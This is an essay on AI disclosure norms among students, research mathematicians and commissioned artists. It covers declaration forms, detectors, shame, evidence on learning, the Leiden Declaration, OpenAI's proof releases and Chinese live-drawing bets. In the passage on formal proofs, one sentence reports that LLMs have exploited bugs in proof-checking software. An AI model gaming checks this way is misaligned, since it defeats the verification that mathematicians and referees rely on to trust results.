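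Accounts of the study disagree about what the 74 per cent refers to. Micallef and Petrovska give it as a share of all students, but Kohli, who interviewed Gonsalves, gives it in *Disclosure or Disarray?* as a share of those who had used AI. If, for example, 74 students in 100 left the declaration blank, but 40 of them had not used AI and thought they had nothing to declare, then 34 of the 60 AI users, or 57 per cent, would have failed to declare it. That would still be a poor result, but much better than 74 per cent.

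*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a similar figure from a small survey at a law faculty, where 71 per cent of 94 respondents said they did not indicate AI use in their work. It also compares university policies and finds no common standard for declarations. Some universities accept a general statement, Hong Kong Metropolitan University asks for a list of each tool and its purpose, and the University of Toronto asks for an appendix of prompts and outputs.

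Some students fail to declare AI use because they don't understand when they need to. *AIDetection* (2025) is a teacher's account of a writing class in which students could use AI if they acknowledged it, a condition they largely ignored. After the second essay, he made them complete a survey in which they judged whether different scenarios called for an acknowledgement and then saw the right answers. Most struggled even with obvious cases, but in later essays they acknowledged AI use correctly. He had also required students who had used AI without saying so to email him the details, so they had learned that he was paying attention as well as what the rule meant.

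Two other courses had better results from the start. At the University of Cape Town, every student in one course completed the declaration, and only a handful seemed dishonest. Times Higher Education's *'Don't be sorry, just declare it'* reports that 214 students responded well to a scheme over two runs of a course. Both accounts come from people close to the schemes, and a completed form may still be false. Still, the accounts suggest that teachers who ask their own class about AI can get better results than a school does with a box on a standard coversheet.

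The incentives around declarations are harder to fix than the wording. In *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026), 46 per cent of surveyed students agreed that universities should require declarations, and 35 per cent were neutral. A student who has followed the rules can declare AI use and feel safer, but one who had an LLM write the essay has a strong reason to hide it. Torvalds made the same objection to labels on AI-written patches. Gonsalves told Kohli that universities have no real way to verify declarations and that students have "no compelling incentive to be truthful". Jeannie Marie Paterson of the University of Melbourne added that if universities punished students solely for what they declared, those who lied would be better off.

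Micallef and Petrovska propose replacing the yes-or-no box with a more detailed form. For written work, it lists six activities, such as planning, generating text and polishing. Students mark their use of AI in each as minor, moderate or extensive and give example prompts. An honest student could then say they had only asked for help with grammar, and filling in the form might feel less like a confession. It would not make a dishonest student truthful, and Micallef and Petrovska have not tested it yet.

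### Can software find the rest?

A university that doesn't trust declarations can run essays through a detector. King's College London chose not to switch on the AI detection in Turnitin, its plagiarism software. *King's guidance on generative AI for teaching, assessment and feedback* explains that staff doubted the tool was reliable and worried about false positives, meaning human work that the software classes as machine-written.

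In the best-known study of detectors and second-language writers, published in 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classed about 61 per cent of these essays as machine-written, but they rarely misclassified essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. Detectors have changed a lot since then, so the figure is not a reliable guide to current products. But the study shows that a detector with a low average error rate can still have a very high one for a particular group.

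A detector can mislead even when it correctly identifies text as partly machine-written, because the student may have broken no rule. For example, a non-native English speaker may draft an essay and have an LLM correct the English. Such students are among those at UK universities who rely on AI regularly, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). In the *AIDetection* class, the teacher looked for unusual characters that LLMs leave in text, which are firmer evidence than style. Every student he flagged who had not acknowledged AI use turned out to have used it. But one class is too small to establish an error rate, and a student can remove the characters by retyping the text.

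Detectors also worry students who have done nothing wrong. *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of UK students who used AI felt stressed that software would wrongly flag their work. Studiosity, which sells student support, commissioned the poll.

### What shame changes

Students may hide their AI use out of shame as well as fear of an accusation. Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities between July and November 2025 for *Stuck in a Spiral*. The interviewers were undergraduates, because students might be less frank with a professor, and they avoided asking directly about shame or guilt. Psychologists distinguish guilt, which is about an act ("I did something wrong") and tends to prompt people to make amends, from shame,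 which is about the self ("I am wrong") and tends to make people hide.

The students mostly hid their use of AI. One turned down her screen brightness and another switched tabs when his professor walked past. A third, who admitted to silently judging classmates for using ChatGPT, avoided using it in front of strangers. One student asked an LLM for help instead of going to her professor's office hours, because she felt he knew she was struggling and she found it harder to talk to him in person.

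Some students felt ashamed of using AI even when it was allowed. One associated AI with cheating, although none of his teachers had explicitly banned it, and felt bad even when he only asked for an example problem. Another felt ashamed when her sister saw her using AI and said, "Oh no, not that." In one class, the students shamed their teacher for using AI to come up with ideas. This comes close to a taboo, since students shame people who have broken no rule.

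Several students described a cycle of using AI, feeling ashamed, resolving to stop, and going back to it when the next assignment was due. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shame and guilt influenced whether students hid their AI use more than whether they used it.

This conclusion fits the interviews, but all 19 students used AI at least every couple of weeks. The sample didn't include students whom shame had kept away from AI altogether, so it can't show how many there are, though there may be quite a few. Wonkhe, a British higher-education publication, surveyed 1,055 students across 52 UK institutions for *Trained to stop learning* (2026), which reports that women were far less likely than men to use AI for assessed work. Many women were anxious that not using it put them at a disadvantage. The survey doesn't establish that shame was why women used AI less.

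Hiding also distorts what students believe about one another. KQED reports on research in which students said they used AI less than they thought others did. They may have understated their own use. In a separate survey of 98 undergraduates, some said that admitting to using AI was like admitting to being "lazy" or unable to do the work alone. Or they may have overestimated everyone else's use, because a classmate using a chatbot is easier to notice than one working without it. That would be a misperceived norm, and students who wrongly believe that everybody else uses AI have one more reason to use it too.

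### AI that explains and AI that does the work

How much the hidden use matters depends on how it affects learning. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, draws on a collection of 1,686 papers, 52 of which met its standard for strong causal evidence. Most of the 52 are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI. "K-12" means American schooling from kindergarten to about age 18, but most of the newer studies took place in universities.

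Walker and colleagues separate AI that produces a student's work from AI that supports learning, for instance by explaining material or guiding practice. The results for AI that produces work are mostly discouraging. In Barcaui's experiment, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In a trial with only 24 students, Chen and colleagues found that beginners in a Canadian programming course who had ChatGPT write complete solutions did well on the task but understood little of what they handed in.

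Rismanchian and colleagues studied the same problem outside the laboratory. Students on an online mathematics platform practised some problems written as text, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, and others based on graphs, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems in supervised tests, where they could not easily use AI. A general decline in effort would probably have affected both kinds, so the most likely explanation is that students had pasted the text problems into a chatbot and missed the practice.

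AI can help students learn, but the gains are uneven. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more both immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who mainly had the AI draft their essays wrote better ones while they had access to it, but lost the advantage on a later essay without it. Those who used it for explanations kept more of their gains. However, the students chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been more diligent to begin with.

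AI can also help by choosing what a student practises next. Chung and colleagues gave 770 Taiwanese high school students the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. Software picked each exercise for some students according to how they were learning, while the others followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Students whose exercises the software picked scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. In a trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues with American middle school students, an AI tutor produced a significant gain on the practised material only if students had to get three answers right in a row before moving on. Scores on a later test did not improve significantly overall.

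Studies disagree about whether an AI tutor should hold back the answer. Bastani and colleagues found that Turkish high school students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in an exam than those whose tutor gave only hints. Cao and colleagues found the reverse with 199 American college students, who learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer and an explanation than from one that started with encouragement and hints. An explained answer can evidently teach students, at least if they read the explanation. In a trial with American university students, making them attempt a task before they could consult AI had no significant benefit.

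The economist David Deming is more optimistic than Walker and colleagues. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counted 49 broadly positive results among 75 studies, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. To check whether researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished, he looked at 14 studies with plans registered in advance. Nine were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set. But 14 studies is a small sample, and counting results this way gives a tiny trial as much weight as a large one. Walker and colleagues conclude that neither type of use consistently improves learning, and that nobody has yet shown that the gains last.

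Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that an AI assistant teachers intended to help college students undermined their engagement and hurt their grades. A little practice with a different AI tutor, however, may have helped struggling middle school students with mathematics.

### Dependence

The evidence that students become dependent on AI is weaker, because much of it comes from surveys that question each student only once. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) surveyed 576 students. Those who preferred quick rewards, or who rated AI as very effective, tended to score higher on a dependency scale. Lower confidence in their own abilities partly explained the association, which was stronger among students who thought people around them accepted AI use. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* (Liu, Zhuang and Wang, 2026), a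 study at two Chinese universities, linked dependence to academic stress and trust in AI.

Neither survey can show that AI erodes confidence, because students who already doubt themselves may be more likely to use it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same students over time, or assign AI use at random long enough for a habit to form.

Some of the students Hamilton and colleagues interviewed used the language of addiction without being prompted. But the cycle they described was not automatic enough to be a habit, since they noticed and regretted what they were doing. They kept going back to AI because of deadlines, so an extra week may help such students more than another warning about AI.

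### Bans, scales and rules that students write

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI. Education Week reported that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. Both are too recent for anyone to know their effect on learning.

The lack of research on schoolchildren is a fair argument for caution. In March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found no high-quality causal study of students using AI in American schools, and by November there were only five. But a complete ban also rules out the uses that have shown better results. In one of those five studies, 58 high school students learned more from an interactive AI version of a textbook than from an ordinary digital one.

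A school can enforce a ban on AI far more easily in the classroom than at home. Deming describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI, where students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home exam. When the professor announced that the final would be in person and supervised, many students dropped the course, and the average on the final was 49 per cent. The exams may have differed in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure the cheating exactly, but it is hard to explain without a lot of cheating. Deming argues that a ban nobody can enforce is unfair to students who obey it. Wonkhe similarly found that inconsistent policies regularly punish the most conscientious students.

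In the survey of more than 6,000 UK students that Times Higher Education reported in July, 67 per cent of AI users said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to. The other third did not say this, even though it was the more respectable answer.

Graded scales replace a single ban with a permitted level of AI use for each task. The most widely used, the AI Assessment Scale by Perkins and colleagues, has five levels, from "No AI" to "AI Exploration". A programming teacher could set "No AI" for a beginners' exercise and a higher level for a final project. Gonsalves favours such instructions over ever more detailed declarations, because they tell students what they may do before they start. Some universities combine scales with declarations. The University of Southampton's *Why and how to construct an AI declaration* describes a standard set of tiers in engineering and physical sciences,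 and a system that varies by module in arts and humanities.

Universities around the world have adopted the scale, and it exists in more than thirty languages. This suggests that teachers find it useful, but does not show that students follow it or learn more. A scale can clear up confusion about what a teacher allows, which was one of the reasons students gave at King's. But it gives teachers no way to enforce its lowest level, and students who feel ashamed of permitted AI use may still hide it at any level.

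The third approach is to have students decide which uses of AI are acceptable. In the Graidients exercise, from Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving, a class places possible uses of AI for a particular assignment along a range from fine to unacceptable. Students may well disagree, and the exercise lets them see where. In Bicchieri's terms, this should help to correct a misperceived norm, because students get better information about what their classmates approve of instead of guessing. In *The Ozempic Problem*, El Mallah, Poon and colleagues praise the centre's classroom resources for helping young people with grey areas, but give no results for them.

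In *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), design students discussed their AI use in workshops and then wrote ten policy recommendations. Some said they relied almost entirely on ChatGPT to complete assignments, which one of them put at 80 to 90 per cent, and others described using AI output without citing it, despite clear prohibitions. Most worried about relying on it too much. The workshops prompted the students to reflect on their AI use, but students willing to spend time on AI policy may be unusually thoughtful, and it is easier to prompt reflection than to change how someone works under a deadline.

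## Mathematicians: disclosure, understanding and credit

Unlike a teacher marking an essay, mathematicians want the finished work, because others can build on a proof whoever found it. But they also expect the people who publish a proof to have learned something from it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) counts it among the field's most important norms that a paper's authors understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

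Mathematicians rarely had to enforce this norm, because hardly anyone could write a long, correct and original proof without understanding it. A new theorem was therefore good evidence of its author's ability. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) point out in *AI and Mathematical Research* that, with AI, people can now put their names to a correct result without understanding it.

*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) reports that LLMs became much better at settling open problems in late 2025. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In July, LLMs settled two more famous conjectures, in graph theory and algebraic geometry. If someone translates such a proof into a formal language like Lean, software can check every step, so people can know the proof is correct before anyone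 understands it.

### More proofs than people can absorb

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that finding a proof has always been just the first of five stages. Someone must then verify the proof and explain it clearly, other mathematicians must absorb it, and eventually it must enter the textbooks. Mathematicians seldom spelled out these later stages because a person who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, taught it to students and gave talks about it.

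AI speeds up the early stages far more than the later ones, so Tao expects unread proofs to pile up. A website that collects Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many of them have no expert who has volunteered to vouch for them, and several of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to check them.

LLMs also tend to explain routine steps at length and hurry over the new idea. Tao worries that even polished writing can hide what is hard about a proof. When he was young, he wrote frustrated notes on a paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, but he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

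Tao's rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can show they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would apply this even to a proof that software has verified. Like LLVM's requirement that contributors answer questions about their code, the rule tests understanding directly, regardless of how much of the work an LLM did. But a journal can't listen to a talk by every author, and a strict version of the rule would keep some correct and useful theorems from being published.

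### A week of new papers

Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, wanted to know how many of his colleagues were using AI and whether they disclosed it. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), he opened every new paper from 14 to 18 September 2026 in the classical analysis and representation theory categories of arXiv, the website where mathematicians post their work. These 152 papers had around 300 authors.

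| Statement about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used in the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

The count misses undeclared use, because a finished proof rarely shows how its author found it. Some of the 85 papers with no statement about AI came from people who hadn't used it and saw nothing to declare, and others probably came from people who had used it and didn't say so. If all the statements are true, the share of papers that used AI in the mathematics could be from 35 per cent, if none of those 85 did, to 91 per cent, if all of them did. De Bie thinks 35 per cent is probably too low. The sample is also small, and news of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations had come out the week before, which may have prompted some authors to mention AI.

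De Bie also tried to change the practice he was measuring. He wrote to each paper's authors, asking them to disclose their use of AI or state that they had used none. If a paper already had a statement, he thanked the authors and sometimes suggested improvements. By the time he published the results, he had received 33 replies, some of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, while others refused on principle to name the model they had used. An arXiv editor promised to look into the matter.

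The emails influenced what Bicchieri calls normative expectations. An author who had never thought about disclosure learned that at least one colleague expected it, and that De Bie was asking the same of everyone else in the category. Such a request may be harder to ignore than a box on a coversheet. But most authors didn't reply, and De Bie stopped after one week instead of the planned two because the work took so long. Publishing the count may have weakened the norm a little by showing mathematicians that most of their colleagues disclose nothing.

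De Bie reports that Springer, which publishes many mathematics journals, plans to require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. He suggests treating the statement like a methods section that lists the models used, the theorems they helped with and what they did, along with any funding or early access from an AI company. This gives disclosure a clearer purpose than the Linux kernel's tag had.

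### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands in September 2025, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others discussed the automation of mathematics. A smaller working group drafted it over the next eight months. One member, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, called this "a long, arduous process", according to *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026). The group published the declaration on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, the discipline's main global organisation. The declaration's website now lists 4,440 signatories.

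The working group started from five values it wanted to preserve and described how AI threatens them. It made 23 recommendations to individuals, professional organisations and funders, and governments. The table matches each value with a threat and a recommendation.

| Value | Threat | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and understanding | LLMs write convincing arguments with errors that are hard to spot | Human authors alone answer for correctness, and supply formal proofs where feasible |
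| Named authors take credit and responsibility | LLMs reuse published ideas without citing them | Authors actively look for the sources of an idea, and give AI systems no credit |
| Anyone can check an argument without private knowledge or equipment | Researchers without access to the best AI fall behind | Governments fund public computing |
| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards | Companies announce results in press releases before anyone can assess them | Results still go through peer review |
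| Mathematicians choose their own questions | Problems that suit AI attract attention whether or not they matter | Funders support laboratories independent of industry |

The declaration lets mathematicians decide for themselves whether to use AI. The working group asks them to consider whether a smaller or non-commercial tool would do, and whether preserving these values is worth some delay. It also asks them to include a section in each paper disclosing the tools and computing resources they used. Ochigame told Gizmodo that disclosure might be the easiest recommendation to put into practice.

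Nobody checks whether signatories follow the declaration, and they probably agreed with much of it before signing. But a public list of thousands of names is good evidence of what mathematicians expect of one another, and it may influence those who haven't signed. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), a paper by mathematicians who worked with LLMs and followed the declaration's principles, reports that doing so improved their understanding of the subject and their relationships with colleagues. They are enthusiasts, so their experience may not be typical.

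Boldt thinks the declaration asks too little of authors who get their results from LLMs. He would always require a formal proof, which the working group asks for only where feasible and appropriate, and would also have authors publish their prompts and the software that guided the LLM. Otherwise, he argues, mathematicians could keep their prompting methods secret, as sixteenth-century mathematicians did with their solution to the cubic equation. When OpenAI released its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, the graph theory result from July, it published the two-page prompt but did not say which version of the model it had used. Others could learn from the prompt how to set several AI agents to work on a problem and have them check one another.

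Boldt considers the objection that these demands are unfair because other mathematicians don't face them. He replies that people who use LLMs do much less work and should carry a higher burden of proof. That reason isn't convincing by itself, because mathematicians don't normally penalise somebody for finding an easy proof. His better reason is that without such demands, referees would have to deal with a flood of hastily generated papers. A formal proof saves referees a lot of checking, but it can still mislead if the formal statement doesn't match the theorem in the paper. LLMs have also found and exploited bugs in the checking software.

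### What mathematicians asked of AI companies

The Leiden working group acknowledged that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions. This became pressing when OpenAI announced that it had many new results without giving details. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asked mathematicians what a responsible company should do in such a situation and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, published on 29 September, had the support of a clear plurality of respondents.

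The group first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Its remaining advice is for companies that do so anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a paper, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians always have. If nobody understands it yet, the company should:

- search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced the ideas, even if its model found them independently;
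- write the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, and formalise it as far as possible;
- deposit it in a scholarly archive that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve;
- help to pay for the work of understanding the result, through existing non-profit bodies and without directing that work.

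The request for money follows the same reasoning as LLVM's complaint about extractive contributions. A company can generate a hundred proofs with little effort and get the publicity, while mathematicians spend years working out what the proofs mean. If the company has to pay for some of that work, it has a reason to consider which results are worth releasing. But the group does not want companies to choose what mathematicians study, so it would have others distribute the money.

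### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had already accepted part of the old norm. In August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it took responsibility for the correctness of proofs its system had generated, and said that claiming human authorship of them would misrepresent how they were produced. It left mathematicians to put the results in context.

OpenAI was less careful about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that one proof relied on ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019, which the company's first press release did not appear to acknowledge. One of the company's critics conceded that its mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. But far more people read a press release than a technical paper, so the public could still think that human researchers had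 been stuck.

On 6 October, a week after the recommendations came out, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is a small proportion, and the quick withdrawals suggest that OpenAI took its responsibility for correctness seriously.

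OpenAI's record on the other recommendations was mixed. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company disclosed giving the model about 4,000 problems, so readers could work out that the model had made progress on roughly one in eleven. This was an improvement, because Tao complains that companies usually announce successes and keep quiet about failures. But OpenAI posted the manuscripts on GitHub instead of in a scholarly archive, and it produced them with an unreleased model, the practice the group had most wanted companies to stop. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

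OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it announced further results, including one on the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it said it was responding to feedback from researchers. It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to study the results, and these experts advised a different way of releasing each result. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

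That description is more honest than presenting the manuscripts as finished papers. It also solves a problem for OpenAI, because nobody expects scientists to understand raw data fully before they share it. The shepherds give mathematicians a real say in how a result reaches them. But OpenAI approached the shepherds, whereas the September group wanted the community to lead the work of understanding.

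OpenAI doesn't need a journal to accept its papers or a university to give it tenure, so mathematicians can't punish it as they might a colleague. But they can withhold their attention and approval, which the company evidently wants, since a proof is poor advertising if experts call it misconduct. This probably explains why OpenAI changed how it presented its results but kept using a model that outsiders could not examine.

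### More knowledge, whoever finds it

Some mathematicians want to keep AI away from certain problems, or ban AI-assisted mathematics altogether. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues against them in *AI and Mathematics* (Juhász, 2026). He thinks research should enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both.

Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but refuse because they value the slow process of running experiments. He argues that if mathematical problems matter to the public, solving them sooner is better, and if they don't, people may reasonably ask why anyone should pay mathematicians to work on them. He compares colleagues who want to protect the familiar way of working to a coachman who, on seeing the first cars, says the real point of travel is the scenery.

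He also doubts that mathematics was ever as courteous as OpenAI's critics suggest. Mathematicians have always raced one another and sometimes stolen ideas, and Juhász says he thinks twice before discussing his own unfinished work. He does not excuse OpenAI's alleged failures of attribution, but thinks people should distinguish them from ordinary competition.

This is a strong argument against a ban, and nobody has explained well what the public gains if a problem stays unsolved longer than necessary. The comparison with cancer is weaker as an argument against the norm of understanding. A drug can cure a patient even if no doctor knows how it works, but a theorem in pure mathematics mostly benefits the public through people who understand it well enough to use it. That may change if AI systems learn to apply theorems by themselves. Juhász also wants to preserve people's ability to understand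 mathematics, so he disagrees with Tao less than it first appears. Tao doesn't want fewer proofs either, but he thinks mathematicians will need to work much harder to absorb them.

### Should disclosure be compulsory?

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, became convinced of the need for compulsory disclosure while selecting papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. In *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026), he reports that the conference received about 50 per cent more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six of these were obviously bad, but the others took more effort to detect. One got good scores from experts who read its polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs were empty.

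Another submission came from people who admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether an LLM's paper could get past human referees, and planned to train their model on the referees' comments. They had not understood or checked its argument, so they could hardly answer for it.

SODA already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer says the rule was so vague that it was practically useless, because violators rarely faced a penalty and few honest authors gave enough detail to help a referee. He therefore wants journals and conferences to demand detailed statements. Specific claims are easier to test than general ones. If an author says that they worked out the main lemma themselves, for example, a referee can ask them about it. Authors who hide that they haven't read their own paper will presumably still lie in a detailed statement.

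Compulsory disclosure may also fail if authors suffer for being honest. Above all, Tao wants to avoid a situation where mathematicians use AI secretly because they fear their colleagues' criticism. Alfes and colleagues similarly think blanket bans would lead mathematicians to hide their AI use. The more a field admires proofs found without AI, the more an author gains by hiding an LLM's help.

Changing what mathematicians get credit for could reduce this temptation. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss the future of research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the field stop giving most of the credit to whoever proves a result first, particularly if an AI tool could have produced the proof with little work. It also recommends that departments reward people who turn an AI's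 proof into readable mathematics, ask good new questions or maintain shared libraries of formal proofs. Authors who hope to be credited for explaining a proof clearly have less reason to hide where it came from.

This would be a big change, since for decades theorems have determined who gets hired. Hiring committees may also find it difficult to stop counting theorems, because judging whether an explanation is good is harder than judging whether somebody proved a theorem first. The summit report still says that authors should understand their papers in detail, unless a large team has clearly divided the work, and that they remain responsible even when their work has been checked formally or by AI.

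### Doctoral students

Juhász's argument for faster discovery is weak when applied to a doctoral thesis, because writing a thesis is partly training to become a mathematician. A student who gets the main theorem of a thesis from an LLM may add to public knowledge but miss that training.

A collective of researchers in symplectic geometry, a branch of pure mathematics, proposed guidelines in *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). They ask students to keep their prompts and the answers in something like a laboratory notebook, declare any AI help with the mathematics, and fully master every result they obtain with AI. Students still need technical knowledge to judge an LLM's answers. The researchers also warn them against spending their doctorates alone with an AI, and advise them to talk regularly with their supervisors and other mathematicians.

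Supervisors should neither forbid AI nor force students to use it. Before they suggest a problem, they should consider whether an AI could solve it quickly, just as they would check that nobody has already published a solution. The researchers want universities to pay for AI tools so that a student's progress doesn't depend on a supervisor's budget.

Doctoral students already face something close to Tao's test when they defend their thesis. The researchers want examiners to check thoroughly that candidates have mastered all their new results, and want universities to allow enough time for this. Examiners can check one candidate far more easily than a journal can check every author, and students who know the examination is coming have a good reason to understand their proofs beforehand.

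## Commissioned artists accused of using AI

Members of some Chinese online art communities have devised a test for illustrators suspected of using AI. The artist draws a new picture on a livestream, often with money at stake, and other members vote on whether AI helped to make the disputed picture. They call this an AI duidu (对赌, a bet between two parties). Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part in one for *But Can You Draw It Live?*.

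### Paying for labour as well as a picture

The communities centre on anime-style drawings of characters. Buyers commission them as birthday presents or social media profile pictures, and often want a character they invented. They find artists on specialised sites such as Mihuashi or through social media, especially Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Many buyers also draw for money.

These buyers know that AI image generators can make pictures from a written request, but they value an artist's effort and care, and they enjoy discussing the character with the artist during the work. They object mainly to being misled. If someone pays for days of drawing and receives an image that took a minute to generate, the artist has cheated them even if they like it. Some also worry that an artist will feed their character designs into an AI system without asking. According to 差评's *23万一场的画师生死局，让几万人在线围观* (2026),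 a Chinese commentary on the bets, many artists regard AI pictures as theft because the generators learned from other people's drawings.

Most people seem to share the preference for human work to some degree. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers showed people the same picture with different labels. People liked paintings less when the label attributed them to AI, and rated them less beautiful, less profound and worth less. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) describes four such studies with 1,708 participants, who found work labelled as AI-made less creative and felt less awe at it. The effect was stronger among those who believed only humans can be creative.

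What people believe about a picture's origin can outweigh what they see in it. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Simone Grassini and Mika Koivisto showed people human and AI pictures. Participants could not reliably tell them apart and on the whole preferred the AI ones, yet they gave lower ratings to whichever pictures they believed were AI-made. In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made work. Respondents could say this without spending anything, but the commission market shows that some people do pay.

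An accusation of AI use can therefore lower the value of an artist's work whether or not it is true.

### Can people recognise an AI picture?

People who see only the finished image are only a little better than chance at telling whether AI made it. Shen and colleagues cite an online experiment by Thomas Roca and colleagues in which 12,500 participants were right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) found that participants correctly identified 76 per cent of AI images and 74 per cent of real photographs. Accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent.

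Even the better of these results would lead to many false accusations. If someone with that accuracy looks at 1,000 pictures, of which 50 are AI-generated, they will correctly suspect 38 of the 50 but also suspect 247 of the 950 that people made. Nearly nine in ten of their suspicions will be wrong.

Experienced illustrators may be better at spotting AI-generated anime drawings than the public is at spotting AI-generated photographs, and they can compare a picture with the artist's earlier work. But they may also be overconfident. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) hypothesizes that people overrate their ability to spot such images because they remember their correct guesses and never notice many of the images that fooled them. This seems likely in art communities too, since members seldom learn for certain how a disputed picture was made.

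People online who suspect that a work was made with AI are sometimes right. Li (2026), in *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening*, reports on two Chinese competitions in July. Viewers noticed oddly uniform characters in a prize-winning piece of calligraphy and distorted text on workers' uniforms in a winning photograph. The organisers confirmed that both entries were AI-generated and withdrew the awards. A commissioned artist usually has no organiser to investigate, and several people told Shen and colleagues that they did not trust the commission sites to investigate either.

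### The four stages of a duidu

An accusation begins when somebody notices extra fingers, contradictory lighting or a style unlike the artist's other work. One accuser published an annotated picture in which a braided necklace broke off where it should have met a string of beads. Most people who have doubts say nothing, and one accuser said others had long kept quiet because they feared the artist's fans. Such silence can lead people to misperceive the norm. Once the accusation is public, a rude or defiant reply often turns it into a challenge. Accused artists proposed the bet themselves surprisingly often.

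Artists used to answer suspicion with a recording of how they made the picture, but AI can now fake the recording. 差评 shows a video, made entirely by AI, in which someone appears to sketch and choose colours in drawing software. A live drawing of a subject the artist has not seen in advance is harder to fake.

**Terms.** The two sides agree on the rules and choose an intermediary to hold the money. Each side commonly puts up two to three times the price of the artist's commissions, though some bet only a public apology. 差评 gives 500 to 2,000 yuan as the usual range and reports one bet of 230,000 yuan. One intermediary told Shen and colleagues that the earliest livestreams involved no money. Members added it because artists could otherwise disappear, and because wrongly accused artists deserved compensation. Neither side trusted the other to hold the stakes, so they needed an intermediary.

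The accuser usually asks the artist to draw something similar to the disputed picture, so that viewers can compare the two. In stricter versions, one device streams the artist's screen while another films their hands and desk. Participants described two hours as normal, but some streams lasted overnight. Audiences ranged from three or four people to several thousand.

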